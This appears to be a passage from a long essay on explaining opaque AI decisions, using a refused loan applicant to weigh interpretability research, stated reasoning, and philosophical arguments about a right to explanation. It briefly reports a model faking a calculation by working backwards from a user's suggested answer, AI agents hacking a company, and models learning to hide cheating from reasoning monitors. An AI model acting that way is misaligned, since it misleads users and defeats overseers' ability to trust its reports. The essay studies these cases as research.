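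The feature for 6 plus 9 also appears outside arithmetic. It is active when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because 36 plus 1959 is 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which suggests that the model uses the feature to calculate the year.

This example shows that an explanation given after an answer can be wrong, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning written before one. If the model had written out the carrying first, those tokens would have been part of the input for its answer. Lindsey and colleagues also give an example of reasoning written before an answer. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt included a user's suggested answer of 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards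 by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the written calculation changed to match.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three other language models and concluded that the models represent numbers as a kind of spiral and add by manipulating the spirals. The models may use different methods, or the two teams' tools may give different descriptions of similar computations.

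### What the graphs leave out

The examples that Lindsey and colleagues published are their successes. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The replacement model is also imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for a smaller language model, their best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, though they had left out the easiest ones. When they study a particular prompt, they add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these corrections, and the two models may still produce the same output by different mechanisms. The graphs also don't explain why the network draws on particular earlier tokens. They showed that the model used the suggested answer of 4, but not why it paid attention to the suggestion.

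According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token, so at three hours per graph, explaining a 400-token letter would take 1,200 hours. An investigator could save time by tracing only the words that express the decision, but each graph could take longer to understand because the loan file might be thousands of words long.

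Newer methods train a language model to describe another model's internal values in words. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, warn that these descriptions can be too vague or include invented details, such as the wrong host for an awards ceremony. Their own method first reconstructs the model's input text from its internal values, then has a separate model answer questions using only the reconstruction. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored an average of 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method, but more than a third of its reconstructions in that test were highly repetitive. Even an accurate reconstruction does not by itself explain what the model did, because the internal values may contain details the model never used, such as an applicant's birthplace.

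### Features that depend on the seed

If sparse autoencoders found the real building blocks of a language model, two autoencoders trained on the same model and data should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs that differed only in their random seed. Because the order of the features is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one autoencoder with its best counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if matching by input weights and matching by output weights both gave the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

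By this standard, two autoencoders for a small language model, Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features in each autoencoder, the figure was 30%. Across nine autoencoders trained on the small model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An older type of autoencoder gave more stable results.

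Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise later work that makes the dependence on the random seed less alarming. Features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstructing the layer's values, and they fall into groups that reappear from one seed to the next. This is a little like two maps of the same town that can both locate every house, although one map's grid is turned 45 degrees from the other's.

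Ghosh and colleagues also found that two autoencoders can reconstruct a layer's values about equally well but learn different features. On the model Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the values almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched the other's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

Two auditors who train their own autoencoders on the same fixed language model could therefore list different features for the same refusal, even though the model's answer is repeatable. This matters most when an auditor fails to find a feature, such as one for birthplace, because an autoencoder trained with another seed might contain it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not a complete list of what the model uses.

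### What the applicant, the auditor and the developer can use

Tracing is unlikely to help our applicant because it takes too much expert labour for an ordinary loan dispute. Stated reasoning could help if the applicant treats it as a claim to check. If the stated reason is the missed payment, the bank can compare refusal rates with and without it. But the bank may not have the full reasoning. Davies and Bearman explain that developers may be reluctant to release it because competitors could train on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information.

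Auditors face the same obstacle. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, describes outside evaluators' access to reasoning as voluntary. When auditors have access, reasoning that cites an applicant's birthplace as a ground for refusal is a strong lead. Reasoning that doesn't mention birthplace is only weak evidence that the model ignored it, so auditors still need to compare applications that differ only in birthplace. With an open-weight model, they can also look for a birthplace feature, suppress it and see whether the refusal rate changes. A change is evidence of discrimination even if other seeds don't produce the same feature, though the auditors should check that suppressing it didn't disrupt something else.

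Developers have the most to gain, because they can read all the reasoning, alter the network and test any suspicion. They can also use a model's stated reasoning to catch misbehaviour without knowing whether that reasoning is a complete explanation. After AI agents at OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running. But developers can ruin this evidence by training on it. If they penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to leave that out and go on cheating.

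## Whether explanation is the right thing to demand

Behind the legal duties and the research lies an argument about what a bank owes the people it refuses. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People may demand a justification for a decision that seriously affects them.
2. A justification has to give the reasons that actually produced the decision.
3. An opaque network does not reveal those reasons.
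4. Its operators must therefore either explain it or stop using it for such decisions.

*The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* mentions a shorter version based on trust: we should not use systems we cannot trust, and opacity prevents trust. That version is easier to answer because a good track record can justify trust, but such a record may not settle what the bank owes our applicant.

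### Loan officers are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that the argument sets a double standard. If the second premise rules out networks, it seems to rule out people as well. A loan officer can state reasons, but may have made them up afterwards without realising it. The article quotes a researcher who says that human credit checkers are more likely to approve a well-groomed young applicant than a dishevelled one. One review found that prejudicial publicity affects judges as well as jurors, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

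People may not notice the double standard. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues blame this on a mistaken belief that we understand how other people make decisions.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but disagree with many of its advocates about what an explanation should contain. Someone can explain why Mary stays in on a Saturday night by saying that she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour, through beliefs and desires, the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms explained at a similar level. A car insurer, for example, could tell a customer that they would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night.

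Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that such explanations sometimes leave out what matters. They discuss Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 whose crash killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the stability software, which pushed the aircraft's nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high could explain this, but would not reveal that the design relied heavily on one sensor. They also argue that because people can redesign algorithms much more easily than brains, people are more responsible for how algorithms behave and should hold algorithms to a higher standard by default.

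The crash illustrates what engineers and investigators need to know, but it is less relevant to our applicant, who doesn't need to repair the network.

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human opacity is safer than that of networks because the hidden processes in people's brains are similar from person to person, and we have long experience of the prejudices they produce. Networks differ in their data and goals, and could discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. This is a good reason to be more suspicious of networks, but it supports extra testing at least as much as it supports demanding explanations.

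The double-standard objection defeats the demand for a complete account of a network's inner workings, since nobody asks that of a loan officer. But the objection doesn't excuse a bank from giving reasons for its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues also say that how much transparency is required should depend on what is at stake. By that principle, a network that scores every applicant needs more scrutiny than an officer who handles a few.

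### Is there a right to explanation?

The first premise still needs a defence, because people often make decisions that seriously affect others, such as ending a relationship, without owing them a justification. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2021) defends a right to explanation within hierarchical institutions that people have not freely chosen to deal with. It argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent their interests and values to decision makers and adapt their behaviour to the decision makers' rules. Opacity seriously threatens this interest, so people need explanations of the rules, covering both what caused a decision and what is supposed to justify it. Vredenburgh argues that institutions can provide these explanations without too great a burden, so people have a right to them.

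This account fits our applicant's situation fairly well. Someone who knows that the bank counts missed payments can dispute the record, point out that an illness caused them, or pay on time in future. But the argument is stronger for a welfare office than for one of many competing banks, unless all the banks rely on the same scores. The claim about cost is also uncertain, because if nobody can state the rules a network follows, the bank may have to replace the network to respect the right.

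According to the research group MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, which opaque systems may make impossible.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right to explanation. *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) argues that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes.

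Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues more generally that explanation is only a means to other ends, which we can often reach in other ways. Several aims discussed earlier can be met without an explanation. An auditor can detect discrimination by comparing the network's decisions on applications that differ only in birthplace, and a record of the data can reveal a typing error. Self-advocacy is harder without an explanation. An applicant who learns only that the network is accurate and unbiased still doesn't know what to say to the bank or what to do next.

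### Reliability in place of reasons

Doctors often justify a treatment without knowing how it works, which casts doubt on the second premise. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that carefully proving medical AI's accuracy is more important than explaining it. Explaining a network also may not explain the disease. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that SHAP and LIME do not by themselves establish biological mechanisms or causes.

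Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) list what could show that an opaque medical system is reliable: testing the software against its specification and against reality, checking that its results are robust, examining its past successes and failures, and consulting experts. They accept that trustworthy results are not enough to justify a doctor's actions, because the doctor still has to consider what would be best to do.

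The main difficulty is that a system can be reliable on average but unreliable for a particular person. Suppose the bank's network makes the right decision for 931 of 950 salaried applicants but only 25 of 50 self-employed ones. It is right 95.6% of the time overall, but only half the time for the self-employed. The bank could discover this without explaining the network, but only if someone thought to test self-employed applicants separately.

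New conditions cause a similar problem. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image. The word identified the type of X-ray machine and had no medical content. A network like this can do well in tests and then become less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment. Rudin criticizes explanation methods but concedes that even an explanation method would have revealed this fault.

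Evidence that a network is reliable doesn't show that a bank's reasons for its lending decisions were acceptable. The network might predict defaults well by using an applicant's address as a proxy for ethnic origin. Patients mostly want a correct diagnosis, so proof of accuracy gives them much of what they need, but a loan applicant can also object to being judged on the wrong grounds, even by an accurate system.

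### Can explanation methods supply the reasons?

The third premise would be false if a separate method could recover a network's reasons. Zerilli and colleagues think simplified accounts of an algorithm can be good enough, because the reasons people give also simplify what happens in their brains.

Rudin replies that a simplified account of a model can predict its outputs well and still be wrong about how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to scores from COMPAS, the risk tool in the *Loomis* case. The formula included race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS does not seem to follow a formula of that kind. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race, including race could have helped the formula match the scores even if COMPAS did not use race.

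An explanation of a black box can leave things out without saying anything false, as a counterfactual does when the bank has tested it on the network. Rudin therefore goes too far when she also argues that every such explanation must be partly wrong because a perfectly faithful one would be identical to the model.

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that some networks have no reasons that we could put into everyday terms. A network that recognises dogs might rely on a quantity such as

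x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ / x₂³

where each x is the colour of a pixel. We can't state this as a belief about dogs, and if software offers an approximate translation, we can't verify that it is faithful. The problem is less severe for loans, because income and debt have plain meanings even if the quantities that a network calculates from them do not.

### Replacing the network with a simpler model

According to the argument, a bank may keep its network as long as the bank can explain it. Rudin would prefer the bank to use an interpretable model, whose calculation is itself the explanation. The usual objection is that simpler models are less accurate. Rudin, a critic of DARPA's notional graph, calls it a myth that they must be, particularly when the data are meaningful facts such as age or income.

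The best-known evidence is a list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Long forms are also more likely to contain data-entry errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

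A program called CORELS produced the list by minimising

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute, although such searches can be very slow on other problems. Anyone can read the list and object to it, for example because it treats every man aged 18 to 20 as a likely offender.

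COMPAS isn't a neural network, so matching it doesn't show that simple rules can replace neural networks. Rudin believes COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 competition by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant to our bank. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit defaults and then explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well. One team won a prize with a model that added up a separate contribution from each factor.

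In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, Rudin and colleagues found that different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. They made much larger gains by interpreting the results and correcting the data. Rudin suspects that accurate simple models are common because many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. All this evidence dates from 2019 or earlier, so it doesn't cover networks that researchers have since designed for tables of data.

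Like the large decision tree described earlier, a long list of rules can still give each applicant a short reason. In Rudin's example, a bank refuses a loan if the applicant meets any one of several conditions, such as having at least four bad past debts, or both a recent missed payment and a high share of overdue accounts. Even if there were hundreds of conditions, one would be enough to explain a refusal. The bank should still list every condition the applicant met, because fixing only one might not lead to approval.

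### Where simple models fall short

Rudin accepts that deep networks perform much better than other methods on images and speech, where the inputs are pixels or sound samples. A short list of rules about pixels would be useless, so Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images and calculate their answers from the similarities. Such a network might identify a sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. However, the network also learns how to measure similarity, so a person can see which parts it matched without knowing why it rated them as similar.

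No interpretable model comes close to a large language model at reading and writing text. A short rule list can't assess a letter explaining a gap in employment, for example. The bank could limit the language model to extracting facts, such as the dates of employment, and use a rule list to make the decision. Staff could then check the extracted facts against the letter.

Rudin suggests two possible laws. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. The second, weaker law would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

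Zerilli and colleagues worry that transparency rules will force people to accept worse decisions. The first proposal largely avoids this danger because it applies only where accuracy is equal. But a regulator would have to decide what counts as equal, which is hard with a small test set, and a company has little reason to look for a model that would make its own product illegal. The second proposal is easier to defend because it would leave the choice open and produce the up-to-date comparisons the debate lacks.

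### What would overturn a refusal

Even a faithful reason may not help an applicant who thinks the refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestability. With recourse, the applicant accepts the decision and learns what to do differently, such as pay off a debt. Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected.

The researchers argue that standard explanations can reveal a mistake near an applicant's case without showing that the refusal itself was wrong. In their example, a decision tree trained on a well-known set of German credit data refused a request for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person's request for 1,382. The tree was unusually poor. They had let it grow without limit, and it was right 68% of the time, when approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. The example therefore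 shows what can go wrong, but not how often this happens with a bank's network.

They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision by the bank's own standards.

A loan applicant can challenge a refusal by showing that the bank used false data and that the network would have approved the loan with the correct data. The applicant needs to see the data and run the network on a limited number of alternatives. The bank could hardly reject this evidence without casting doubt on its own network. The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already entitles people to learn which of their data a company used.

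**Conflicting models.** The bank reports how many equally good models would have approved the loan. Suppose it trains 50 such models, and 20 of them approve. Whichever decision is right, at least 20 models are wrong about this applicant, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

That figure shows that the bank's method is unreliable for this applicant, which is a good reason for a human review but a weaker one for automatic approval. It isn't the probability that this refusal was wrong, because the 20 approvals might be the mistakes. Agreement among the models doesn't prove that a refusal was right, because they may all make the same mistake.

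The model might not have considered some relevant facts, such as that an applicant missed payments while in hospital or has a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions make the best possible use of that evidence. A bank rarely has a model that includes the new fact, so in practice an employee has to judge how much it matters.

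An interpretable model would help with this last kind of evidence, because users can see which facts it leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime and that many judges may not know this. A judge who wrongly assumes that the score includes it could give the seriousness of the crime too little weight.

The proposal's main attraction is that the bank could provide all three kinds of evidence without being able to explain its network. An explanation could still save time by showing an applicant with hundreds of data entries which ones to check first. The bank would also have to train and check many models, pay staff to read what applicants send in, and risk revealing trade secrets to people who query its network. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that if a company can't support challenges, it is questionable whether it should automate the decision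 at all. They argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to this evidence, since Article 22 lets people express their point of view and contest a decision, but none of the court rulings they cite establishes such rights.

Their proposal deliberately leaves out ethical objections to the bank's standards. An applicant who says the network learned from discriminatory lending records can't win by showing that the bank misapplied its own policy. That applicant would need the kind of evidence auditors collect by comparing groups. The proposal also works best when the bank wants to correct its mistakes. A bank that wanted to defend its refusals could choose 50 models that all gave the same decision as the original. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the models drawn at random, without regard to the applicant's data, but they leave open who should provide the evidence when the two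 sides' interests conflict.
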